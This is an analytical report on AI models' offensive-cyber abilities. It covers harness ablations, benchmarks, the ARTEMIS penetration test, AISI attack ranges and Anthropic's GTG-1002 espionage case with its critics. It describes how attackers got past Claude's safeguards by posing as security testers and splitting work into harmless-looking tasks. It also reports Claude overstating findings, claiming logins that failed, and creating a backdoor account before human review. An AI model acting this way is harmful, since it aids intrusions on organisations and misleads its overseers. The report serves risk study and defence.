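The Incalmo results may mean that the models could already work out what to do and lacked only the skill to do it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 seems to fit this explanation. In Anthropic's comparison of its models, Sonnet 3.5 on its own never scanned the Equifax network. It searched the attacker's machine instead, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and stopped. With Incalmo handling the details, the same model took the data from all 48 databases.

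But Incalmo also did some of the planning. A model that can choose only from five sensible tasks has few chances to do something irrelevant. Singer and colleagues used ten models and ten of the networks to test how much each part contributed, by removing it.

When the researchers took away the models' access to the database and the route finder, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks, so they could do some planning without this help. When the researchers instead replaced the five tasks with 19 smaller ready-made actions, such as reading a file, no model succeeded on any network. The models could still consult the database and the route finder, and they did not have to write exploits, so badly written exploits cannot explain the failure. The models could decide to take over a server, but they could not reliably put together the many small actions this required.

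The researchers also tried giving execution back to a model. On three networks, Sonnet 3.5 chose the tasks and other copies of it carried them out, with up to ten interactions per task. When the copies handled all five kinds of task, the system failed on all three networks. When a copy handled only the movement between machines, which was the hard part of the chain, and conventional software did the rest, the system succeeded on all three. One would expect this, because each unreliable step lowers the chance of completing a long chain.

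The models were fairly good at choosing the next large goal but much worse at breaking it into small actions and getting all of them right, so their weakness was in detailed planning as well as execution. Smaller, cheaper models with Incalmo did better than large models without it on nine of ten networks, so an attacker with similar software would not have needed the best model.

The scores are weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, because the networks contained only known flaws and nobody defended them. Anthropic acknowledges that the team built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind. Even with that advantage, the models failed on three networks because they did not account for how a network can look different when scanned from inside. In other cases they stopped after reaching one valuable target, although the route finder could have shown them more.

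Some models soon needed less help. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, completed the Equifax simulation in two of five attempts using only standard tools. It identified the software on the web server and wrote a working exploit for its known flaw without looking anything up. On five of the nine networks in that test, it still made no meaningful progress without Incalmo. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic concluded that the model still had "a critical gap" in its ability to run mostly autonomous end-to-end operations. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought the speed of the change mattered more, and wrote in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that models were improving "faster than I expected".

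### Knowing about attacks and carrying them out

A model might also fail because it lacks knowledge of security, but a benchmark from October 2025 suggests that this was rarely the problem. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, combined five kinds of test, including multiple-choice quizzes, CTFs, cyber ranges and contests between models. They reported that models scored 70% to 89% on knowledge but only 20% to 40% in the contests. (A few of the individual quiz scores were lower, down to 61%.)

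In each 20-minute match, two teams receive identical vulnerable machines. Each team has one AI agent that attacks the opponent's machine and another that repairs its own. Teams earn points for breaking in and for keeping their own services running.

The gap between the quizzes and the contests is less informative than it looks, because a win rate compares two models and doesn't measure how much of an attack either can complete. The 20% to 40% is the share of matches a model won, and another 40% to 50% ended in ties. Two perfect players would tie every time and have a win rate of zero. The match records are better evidence of weakness, because they show few successful break-ins and many services that stopped working properly.

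All three models scored higher on the cyber ranges than on the CTFs from Cybench, so a range is not always harder than a set of separate puzzles. GPT-5 scored 60% on the ranges and 28% on the CTFs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50% and 46%, and alias1, the researchers' own model, scored 50% and 31%.

The explanation probably lies in the ranges. The paper describes them as realistic networks, but its list of the techniques the ten ranges require doesn't include lateral movement. Many involve a short chain of breaking into a system and then gaining higher rights on it, so a 50% score doesn't mean that a model could complete half of an intrusion through 50 machines.

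CAIBench clearly shows that knowing a technique is different from being able to use it. Alias1 answered 89% of the questions correctly on one quiz but solved 31% of the Cybench puzzles. The choice of harness also mattered. In its makers' own harness, Alias1 scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best agent, but that comparison included only two of the easiest machines. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which made both the model and the harness, so that result in particular needs independent confirmation.

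### ARTEMIS against professionals on a live network

Unlike the tests above, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a network that people relied on. The Stanford-led team invited ten professionals to search for flaws in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. It gave the same task to six existing AI agents and to ARTEMIS, a harness it had built.

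In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a task list and notes, and creates other agents to work on different targets at the same time. A separate checking stage tries to remove false alarms and duplicates. When a session becomes too long, ARTEMIS summarises its progress, clears the model's memory and resumes. The researchers tested one version that used GPT-5 throughout and another that used several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

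The researchers scored each confirmed flaw by how serious it was and how technically difficult it was to find and exploit. Participants got more credit for exploiting a flaw than for only showing that it existed. The researchers asked the professionals for at least ten hours of work and counted only the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS run.

| Participant | Place out of 15 | Findings submitted | Share valid |
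|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 2 | 11 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% |
| CyAgent (from Cybench) with Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 57% |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% |

The version in second place found nine valid flaws and beat nine of the ten professionals. It cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 the researchers give for a professional. The $18 an hour also mentioned in the paper's summary was the cost of the GPT-5 version, which came seventh.

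Humans raised fewer false alarms. Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings, while almost half of the findings from the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS were wrong. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password. The server had returned "OK" while sending the failed login back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

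ARTEMIS also struggled with anything that required a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page for remote access. ARTEMIS found the page but reported only minor problems with it and moved on. The same limitation helped it on an older server whose page modern browsers would not load. The professionals gave up on that server, but both versions of ARTEMIS exploited it because they worked without a browser.

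The comparison between harnesses is probably more informative than the ranking. GPT-5 beat five professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, two in Codex and none in CyAgent. Codex marked the job complete in under 20 minutes. On Cybench, however, GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. ARTEMIS helped the model organise a long job on a large network, which Cybench's puzzles barely test, but it did not add to the model's knowledge of hacking.

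Incalmo also took part and found nothing. It had helped a model succeed on 37 of 40 simulated networks, but its designers had not planned for this real one. It stalled during early reconnaissance, which Lin and colleagues blame on its rigid set of tasks.

Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed. With hints, it found each of them at least once. The researchers concluded that it had more trouble recognising a flaw than exploiting it, whereas Sonnet 3.5 had needed help mainly with execution. GPT-5 was a newer model, and it had to notice a few weaknesses among thousands of machines, so what held models back depended on both the model and the task.

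ARTEMIS placed second in a study that counted separate flaws and did not ask anyone to reach a final objective, so its rank does not mean it was the second-best intruder. The best professionals were more likely to use one flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report a flaw and look for another. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The study had ten professionals and only one ten-hour result for each version of ARTEMIS, so the exact rankings could easily change in a repeat.

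### Do tests of single tasks understate the danger?

In December 2025, Irregular published the design of CyScenarioBench, its benchmark with separate levels for tasks, paths and campaigns. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* presents such scenarios as successors to quizzes and hacking-competition puzzles, which it calls "often unrealistic".

Irregular starts with a real incident and works out the decisions the attacker faced. It turns these into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes and what each step requires. It then builds a new network on which a model has to find its way through the tree. The networks include monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees, some easier to fool than others. In some scenarios, the model has to pick out login details from a recording of a meeting. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so they do not end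 up in training data.

The company argues that tests of single tasks "conceal these integration failures and therefore underestimate operational risk". Integration failures are failures to put separate tasks together. As stated, the argument seems backwards, because a test that hides a model's failures would overestimate the model's risk.

The argument makes more sense for people who use AI. Irregular is especially concerned about novices, who need a model to tell them what to do next, explain errors and keep track of the whole attack. A test of exploit writing does not measure how well a model gives this help. A model with mediocre exploit skills could still guide a novice through an attack that relied on stolen passwords and ready-made tools, and a task test would then understate the risk.

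Others object to using such scores to judge risk at all. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) criticises the many papers that treat a completed task as direct evidence of danger, and calls for assessments that also consider how attackers operate and what harm would follow. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) adds that the main benchmarks use different tasks, harnesses and definitions of success, so their scores cannot be compared directly or turned into an estimate of real-world risk. On this view, a high score can overstate the danger because a real attack requires much that the test leaves out.

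Whether an exploit score overstates the threat from a model depends on who or what supplies the abilities the model lacks. Suppose a model writes excellent exploits but loses track of a network after an hour. If someone tells it to attack a company on its own, it will probably stall, and its exploit score will have overstated the threat. But if a criminal group already knows how to move through a network and has nobody who can write exploits, the same model can write them, and its exploit score is a fair guide to how much it helps the group.

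Software can also supply the missing abilities, as Incalmo did for small models. A cautious test would therefore measure a model on its own, with a strong harness, and with human helpers of different skill levels. None of the 2025 studies did all three.

Irregular's own results from this period support the view that task scores overstate the danger of attacks by a model working alone. In its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, success on the hardest single tasks rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. The company still judged that models could not carry out fully autonomous intrusions, because they were good at choosing the next command but poor at strategy, and longer attack chains remained an effective barrier. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex similarly found that the model had knowledge of the individual techniques but could not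 reliably order and adapt them over a long attempt.

### The failures that recurred

The studies used different models, networks and definitions of success, so they cannot show which failure was most common overall. But the same problems appeared repeatedly, and researchers found at least a partial remedy for most of them.

| Failure | Example | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in commands | Gemini 2.0 Flash used options that did not exist (Rodriguez and colleagues) | Conventional software that carries out the task |
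| Irrelevant or repetitive steps | 47% to 90% of tasks in the best ordinary harness did not serve the goal (Singer and colleagues) | A short list of useful tasks |
| Losing track of the network | Long outputs filled the model's working memory (Singer and colleagues) | A database of machines and passwords |
| Misreading a result | ARTEMIS mistook a failed login for a successful one (Lin and colleagues) | A separate check of each finding, though some errors got through |
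| Unstable footholds | The model repeated a break-in for every new command (Singer and colleagues) | A lasting connection to each captured machine |
| Stopping too early | Codex finished in under 20 minutes on a network of 8,000 machines (Lin and colleagues) | A supervisor with a task list |

These failures often cause one another, and a misread result may look like bad planning. This is one reason the studies differ on whether planning or execution was weaker.

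These tests were all published in 2025, and some of the models were already old by the end of that year. Later models improved unevenly. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that this open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, was still strongest on single tasks. But in 2026 UK AISI observed Claude Mythos Preview carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when directed to. The models in the 2025 studies had rarely managed this without specialised software.

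## August to November 2025: an espionage campaign run largely by AI, and the dispute about it

In the tests of 2025, models failed mostly when they had to run a whole attack alone. Real attackers could give a model the work it did well and do the rest themselves. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published two such cases in the second half of the year, and the later one started a dispute about how much the AI had done.

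### Data extortion with a person in charge

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal, whom the company labels GTG-2002, who used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

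The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions that listed preferred methods and described the work as authorised security testing. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped collect passwords during live break-ins, and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It also read the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much each could pay. It then wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and in a few cases more.

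Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic said of the same case that humans "remained very much in the loop directing operations". The two statements are compatible if Klein meant that Claude took part in every stage, from scanning to the ransom note, while a person directed it throughout. Klein also said that one person had done what would once have taken a team.

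### The September campaign

In mid-September Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by other users of Claude Code. It disclosed the case on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims or give an exact number.

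The attackers had built a harness, which Anthropic calls a framework. It ran many copies of Claude Code and connected them to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other software. It gave each copy a small job, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked. The harness recorded their findings, so an attack could resume days later without anyone reconstructing its progress.

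Splitting up the work also hid its purpose, because each job looked harmless on its own. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. Logan Graham of Anthropic testified to Congress in December that they used many accounts and routed their traffic through a private network that concealed its origin (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

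Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack activity it could confirm. An automated system flagged it, and staff then spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as they found them.

Anthropic's account does not make clear whether Claude or the harness around it divided and sequenced the work. It says that Claude broke complicated attacks into separate tasks and assigned them to other copies of itself, but the next paragraph calls Claude an "execution engine" inside a larger system, whose "orchestration logic" tracked the attack and decided when to move to the next phase. If Claude did this, it was planning much of the attack, but if ordinary code written by the attackers did, Claude was closer to a very capable assistant following a programmed procedure. The difference matters because in the Incalmo tests, models that failed on their own often succeeded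 once other software had narrowed their choices.

### Who did what in each phase

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting the campaign | Very little | Chose the targets and persuaded Claude to cooperate |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Listed and mapped the targets' systems, several targets at a time | Started the work and reviewed the results |
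| 3. Finding and exploiting flaws | Found flaws, wrote and tested exploits, then used them | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| 4. Credential theft and lateral movement | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the logins and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted records and ranked them by intelligence value | Approved the final selection of data to take |
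| 6. Documentation | Kept records of the whole attack | Could use the records to hand over or resume the work |

A person began each attack by entering a target. Claude then examined several organisations at once and kept separate notes on each. In one of the networks the group broke into, Claude mapped the internal structure and picked out valuable systems such as databases. Across other targets it catalogued hundreds of services. Claude carried out this stage with close to full autonomy, but Klein explained in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that it then returned a list of what it had found and did not start the next step until a person had reviewed the list.

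In an example from the account of the third phase, Claude scanned a target and found a flaw that let an outsider make the organisation's server send requests on their behalf, which can expose systems that are closed to the internet. Claude researched how to exploit the flaw, wrote an exploit, confirmed that it worked and produced a report. After an operator read the report and gave approval, Claude used the exploit to gain a foothold and began looking for administrative pages and other internal services. Claude's work took one to four hours, and the operator's took two to ten minutes.

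In this example, the operator gave approval after Claude had tested the exploit on the target. Hostile action had therefore already begun, and the approval marked the group's commitment to entering the network.

Once inside, Claude collected login details from internal services and configuration files. It tried them on databases, internal APIs and logging systems, and learned how the network's parts were connected. Anthropic's descriptions differ somewhat on how much human approval this required. In its overview, Anthropic says people authorised the use of stolen logins for lateral movement, but in its account of this phase, it says they only reviewed the logins and approved access to "particularly sensitive systems". Under the second description, Claude could have moved through much of a network without human approval.

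Claude had the most freedom when collecting data. In one example, which took two to six hours, it logged in to a database with stolen credentials, extracted account details and password hashes, and identified the accounts with the most privileges. It created a new account so the attackers could return later. It downloaded the results, sorted them by sensitivity and usefulness, and wrote a summary. A human operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing this work and approving what to take.

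Creating that account was risky because a security team may notice an unexpected new user. In Anthropic's example, the model created it before the operator's review. The operators evidently kept control of the large decisions but accepted that the model would make some consequential ones on its own.

Claude's records of the attack were also useful outside the harness. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions had achieved their aims, and written records make access much easier to hand over. Claude wrote them without being asked to stop for approval.

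### What the 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic's best-known claim is that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign, though the wording varies. The full report applies the figure to "tactical operations", while Anthropic's shorter post of the same title applies it to the whole campaign. Graham described it to the House Committee on Homeland Security as the share of the campaign's tasks in his written testimony, and as the share of work that people previously had to do in his spoken testimony.

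These are different quantities, since a campaign might consist of 90% routine tasks that together account for half the effort. Anthropic says it based the estimate on the operation's speed, the number of requests and patterns of activity, but it did not publish a calculation. The figure is best read as an informed estimate of how the labour was divided.

Graham also told the committee, in what he called a preliminary assessment, that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one human operator. One person out of eleven is about 9%, close to the lower end of the 10 to 20% share that Anthropic attributes to people.

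The times in the two examples suggest a similarly small share for the operators, between 1% and 14% of the combined working time, depending on which ends of the ranges are combined. The rest of their 10 to 20% presumably went to choosing targets, starting the attacks and checking results. However, hours of model and human time are not really comparable, since a model can read thousands of records in the time it takes a person to read a few.

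None of these measures shows how independent the model was. Anthropic says the operators had to intervene at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign, and those interventions determined whether the attack went ahead.

A model can do 90% of the work in an intrusion and still fail at most of the intrusions it attempts alone. Suppose that an attack on Tarnbrook Valves consists of 50 jobs and that people do five of them. They choose the company, approve the break-in, check that the stolen passwords are real, approve the use of the technician's login and decide which design files to take. The model does the other 45, or 90%. If it also had to do those five jobs and got each one right 80% of the time, it would get all five right in only 33% of attempts.

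The model may also have been able to make all five decisions correctly, and the operators may just have wanted to keep control. Spies have good reasons to be careful about which governments they provoke and which systems they touch. The model's share of the work would still be 90%. An approval step shows that a person took part in a decision, but not that the model was unable to make it.

The percentage also seems to leave out the work of building the harness. Klein told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the operation and that people did it. They had to write the software, set up servers and connect the hacking tools. After that, an operator could enter a target and click a button. The building work might be modest per target when spread over 30 targets, but a group that could not build the harness could not have run the campaign. Klein said Anthropic had not called the attack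 "fully automatic or fully agentic" because it depended on a human operator.

Anthropic at first overstated Claude's speed, writing that it had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person typing each instruction, which supports the claim that much of the operation was automated. But speed is little evidence of how well the model made decisions, because a simple script can also work quickly.

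### Passwords that did not work

Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. Anthropic reports that Claude claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Of the two errors, a false password is usually easier to detect because the login fails, although the attempt may alert the defenders. Recognising that a supposedly secret document is already public requires knowledge of the subject. If nobody has that knowledge, the mistake may go unnoticed until the stolen material reaches an intelligence analyst.

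ARTEMIS had made a similar mistake on the university network, so the weakness was not unique to this operation. Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, thought unreliability might explain why the group succeeded so rarely (*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray, 2025).

Graham also told the House committee that the attack could not proceed without people at several points, and that it produced no fundamentally new techniques. Claude applied known methods to many systems at once.

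The group also used ordinary tools, mostly open-source software that professional security testers use, such as network scanners, password crackers and programs for exploiting databases. Its own programming went into connecting these tools to Claude. Anthropic concluded from this that attackers increasingly gain power by coordinating common tools, and that the method could therefore spread quickly, but critics drew a different conclusion from the same facts.

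### The critics' case

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces that other organisations can look for in their own records, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or the digital fingerprints of their files. Without these details, Murray explains, defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes an offensive security specialist, who writes as djnn, as saying that the paper "smells like bullshit". The specialist noted that the report did not even name the tools, and said that little of it was verifiable.

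The Stack contrasted the report with one that Volexity, a security company, had published in October 2025. Volexity also described suspected Chinese hackers who used language models, but it included technical indicators. The comparison supports the complaint about practical usefulness. Indicators would not have settled the main question, however, because a victim can see which files the intruders copied but not whether a person or a model chose them. Volexity itself inferred the use of AI from several signs, including nonsensical decisions by the attackers, and warned that no single piece of evidence could prove it.

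The best evidence about Claude's role was therefore in Anthropic's own logs. Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had truly accelerated, how often people had intervened or how reliable the results had been. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures, as CyberScoop reported. Some of this material might help other attackers, but Anthropic also did not publish counts of failed attempts and human interventions, which would have carried much less risk.

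Anthropic was also reporting on its own product. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of using "dubious studies" to frighten politicians into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta also had an interest in the matter, since it published such models itself. The Stack pointed to a 2024 claim by Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, that one of the company's models could find complex flaws in source code with very simple prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan then showed that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and its fix.

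Anthropic had both something to gain and something to lose from the story. It made Claude look powerful, and the report ends by presenting Claude as important for defence. Graham used the case to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China. But the company also had to admit that attackers had deceived its model, evaded its safeguards for up to two weeks and used the model to break into government agencies. These admissions make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the campaign. It may still have exaggerated the model's part in it, which was the more plausible charge. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported both accusations from critics.

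The low number of successes was another reason for doubt. The group attacked about 30 organisations and got into only a few, which Murray and others found unimpressive for what Anthropic had called a fundamental shift. (CyberScoop's article gives 30 as the number breached, but that was the number targeted.)

The success rate is hard to judge without knowing how often human spies fail against similar targets, or why these attacks failed. A low rate may be good enough for an attacker who can try many targets with little effort. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, a group attacking 30 organisations would get into three on average, and would have a 96% chance of getting into at least one. That would satisfy a group looking for useful secrets at any large technology company, but not one ordered to break into a particular ministry.

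Many critics thought existing automation could have done the same work. Beaumont wrote that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Researchers cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* agreed that AI could speed up jobs such as analysing logs. They had not found that AI agents automated attacks much better than decades-old hacking tools, or that agents could yet complete multi-step tasks without human input. Daniel Card, a security professional, complained that many organisations still used poor passwords and left known servers unpatched, so attackers could already do great damage with simple scripts.

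This objection is strong for scanning, password guessing and the use of known exploits, which conventional software had long automated. It is weaker for other work that Anthropic attributes to Claude, such as writing a new exploit for a flaw found in a scan, reading stolen records to judge their intelligence value, and changing the plan when a login opens an unexpected system. A scanner does none of this, so Claude's use of familiar tools does not show that those tools could have replaced it. Whether Claude did this work well is uncertain.

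### Was it China, and why Claude?

Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Klein told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that the targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and were inactive on a Chinese holiday. Graham later added that the operators took lunch breaks. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

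The operators' office hours and holidays suggest where they worked but do not identify their employer. The overlap in infrastructure is better evidence, but outsiders could not examine it. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking.

Some observers found the choice of tool strange. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why Chinese hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, said that a state group seeking secrecy would be better off with a private model, since a large American company was likely to notice the activity. She suggested that the hackers might have wanted publicity to show Washington what they could do.

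Graham's simpler explanation was that Claude was among the best models available and that restrictions on chips had held back Chinese alternatives. The attackers also spread their work over many accounts and concealed where their traffic came from. This also counts against Saade's theory, because a group that wanted to be caught had little reason to hide, although it might have done so to make the discovery look convincing.

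### Replies, testimony and a place in MITRE's catalogue

Klein answered the complaint about missing indicators by saying that Anthropic had shared them with technology companies, research laboratories and other organisations with which it had agreements. "Within private circles, we are sharing," he told CyberScoop. Graham repeated this to Congress and said that the recipients included other leading AI companies. This sharing can help defenders who receive the indicators, but it did not help other security researchers check Anthropic's account.

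In November the House Committee on Homeland Security invited Anthropic to testify. The committee's announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". That description was more cautious than the phrase in Anthropic's post, "without substantial human intervention", and fits the published facts better.

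Graham testified under oath at a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing on 17 December. He confirmed that the techniques were known, that the tools were largely public, that most attempts had failed and that people had to approve important steps. Michael Coates, a security investor who had led security at Mozilla, told the hearing that the attack's methods might not have been new, but that the use of AI to coordinate them was "a critical development". Royal Hansen, a vice president at Google, said that the attackers were in many ways using "commodity tools that we already have", and urged defenders to automate their own work in the same way. By then the two sides agreed about more than their language suggested, but they still disputed how well the model had coordinated the attack and how much difference that had made.

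MITRE added the campaign to version 19 of ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' methods, which security teams around the world use. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates that version to 28 April 2026. The entry lists more than two dozen techniques, from scanning address ranges to creating an account for later access. MITRE describes the attackers as a "likely China nexus espionage actor" and writes that the AI agents worked "with minimal human involvement".

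MITRE's entry for GTG-1002 supplied the list of techniques that djnn had said was missing from the original report, and it shows that MITRE considered the case credible enough to include. But the entry does not independently confirm the case. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns: Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* shows that its two sources are both Anthropic's own publications of November 2025. For an attack on Polish energy companies added to the catalogue at the same time, MITRE cites Poland's national cyber response team and two security companies.

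Anthropic returned to the case in June 2026 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which compared the ATT&CK techniques used by 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16, but dozens of accounts that the company rated as medium risk had used a similar number, and several low-risk ones had used more than 30.

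Judged only by its list of techniques, the campaign looked ordinary, as Beaumont said. Guru and colleagues argue that it stood out because the attackers had joined the techniques into one operation in which Claude ran commands and chose what to do next. ATT&CK had no category for this. Guru and colleagues gave the attackers the maximum risk score of 100, but Anthropic devised the score itself, and it includes the harm an attack caused, so it adds little to their argument.

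Among the other accounts, about two-thirds of the users (560 of 832) had asked Claude to help develop malware, which they could do before an attack began. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic had caught and could describe in detail, so it may not represent attackers in general. Still, the figures suggest that most people who misused Claude that year wanted help with separate tasks. GTG-1002 belonged to a small minority that used it inside victims' networks.

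### How people and software filled the gap

Anthropic found that, without specialised attack software or human help, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, still fell short of running mostly autonomous attacks. GTG-1002 had both the software and the human help, so its campaign does not conflict with that finding.

The attackers' harness used much the same remedies researchers had tried on simulated networks, such as keeping a record of discovered systems and giving each copy of the model a narrow job. People checked doubtful results and decided when an attack should go further, because the software was not good enough at either.

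This help took little of the operators' time once the harness existed. If each of the 30 targets had needed six decisions, and each decision had taken 20 minutes, the longest time in Anthropic's examples, the total would have been 60 hours, or about a week and a half of work for one person. With four two-minute decisions per target, it would have been four hours. Checking false results would have added to this, while attacks that failed early would have needed fewer decisions.

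For a well-staffed espionage group, full autonomy would therefore have saved little labour. It would matter more to criminals who wanted to attack thousands of organisations or lacked the expertise to judge the model's results. Anthropic warned that less experienced groups could now "potentially" carry out attacks on this scale. In 2025 that was still a prediction, because the attackers in this campaign were skilled enough to build the harness and recognise when Claude was wrong. Attackers in 2026 would have ready-made harnesses, and some would remove the human operator altogether.

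## February to July 2026: the first complete simulated attacks, and how fast scores rose

In the espionage campaign of 2025, people chose the targets, checked doubtful results and approved the main steps. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network without such help. Earlier models had always stopped partway through. By late July at least four other models had also completed the attack. The network was small and weakly protected, and nobody was defending it.

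### Two simulated networks

AISI used two ranges to test whole attacks. The Last Ones imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets, which are sections with limited traffic between them. The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords. According to The Decoder, it has to find flaws, steal login details, move from machine to machine and finally reach a protected database. AISI first estimated that an expert would need 14 hours for this and later raised the estimate to 20.

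Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run a plant's machinery. The attack has only seven steps, but it was much harder for models.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest, completed 9.8. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never completed more than three.

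The best single run on The Last Ones reached 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. The researchers estimated that those steps would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the full attack, or 43% of the time. That is an average of about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and 48 minutes for each of the last ten.

### What a larger token budget bought

Folkerts and colleagues also raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and the models got up to 59% further. Progress was log-linear, so each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of steps, with no sign of levelling off.

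Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, the figure AISI gave in April. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so each doubling added just under two steps on average. At about $85 per 100 million tokens, going from 10 to 20 million costs about $8.50 more, and going from 50 to 100 million costs about $42 more for the same average gain.

If the trend continued, averaging 32 steps would take about 38 billion tokens and cost about $32,000 per attempt. That is far more tokens than AISI tested, and the trend might not hold. An attacker could also wait for a better model. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens, so two months of progress between models raised the average about as much as a tenfold increase in the token budget had.

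Larger token budgets had not always helped. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with Irregular, explains that many earlier models soon stopped making progress because they lost track of their situation or could not recover from failures. More tokens mostly made their failures more expensive. Frontier models from November 2025 onwards could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. About 8% of AISI's narrow tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

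Tests run with the usual token limits would also have missed the first complete attacks. *More compute, more capability* (AISI, 2026) reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. AISI found that the tokens a model needs for a task rise roughly in line with the time a person needs, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions.

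### Money in place of skill

Folkerts and colleagues point out that an operator needs no particular technical knowledge to let a model use more tokens. In 2025, by contrast, the main ways to get a model through a long attack were to build a specialised harness, as the makers of Incalmo and the GTG-1002 attackers did, or to have someone with experience check its work, and both required skilled people. With Opus 4.6, an operator could get several steps further by raising the token limit and paying for the extra tokens.

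RAND found other signs that operators needed less skill. Claude Code could write and run attack scripts on demand, and chatbots could help people who had trouble installing Claude Code. RAND also saw one model use the progress another had made on the same target, which saved time and money. An operator could therefore start an attack with one model and leave the rest to another.

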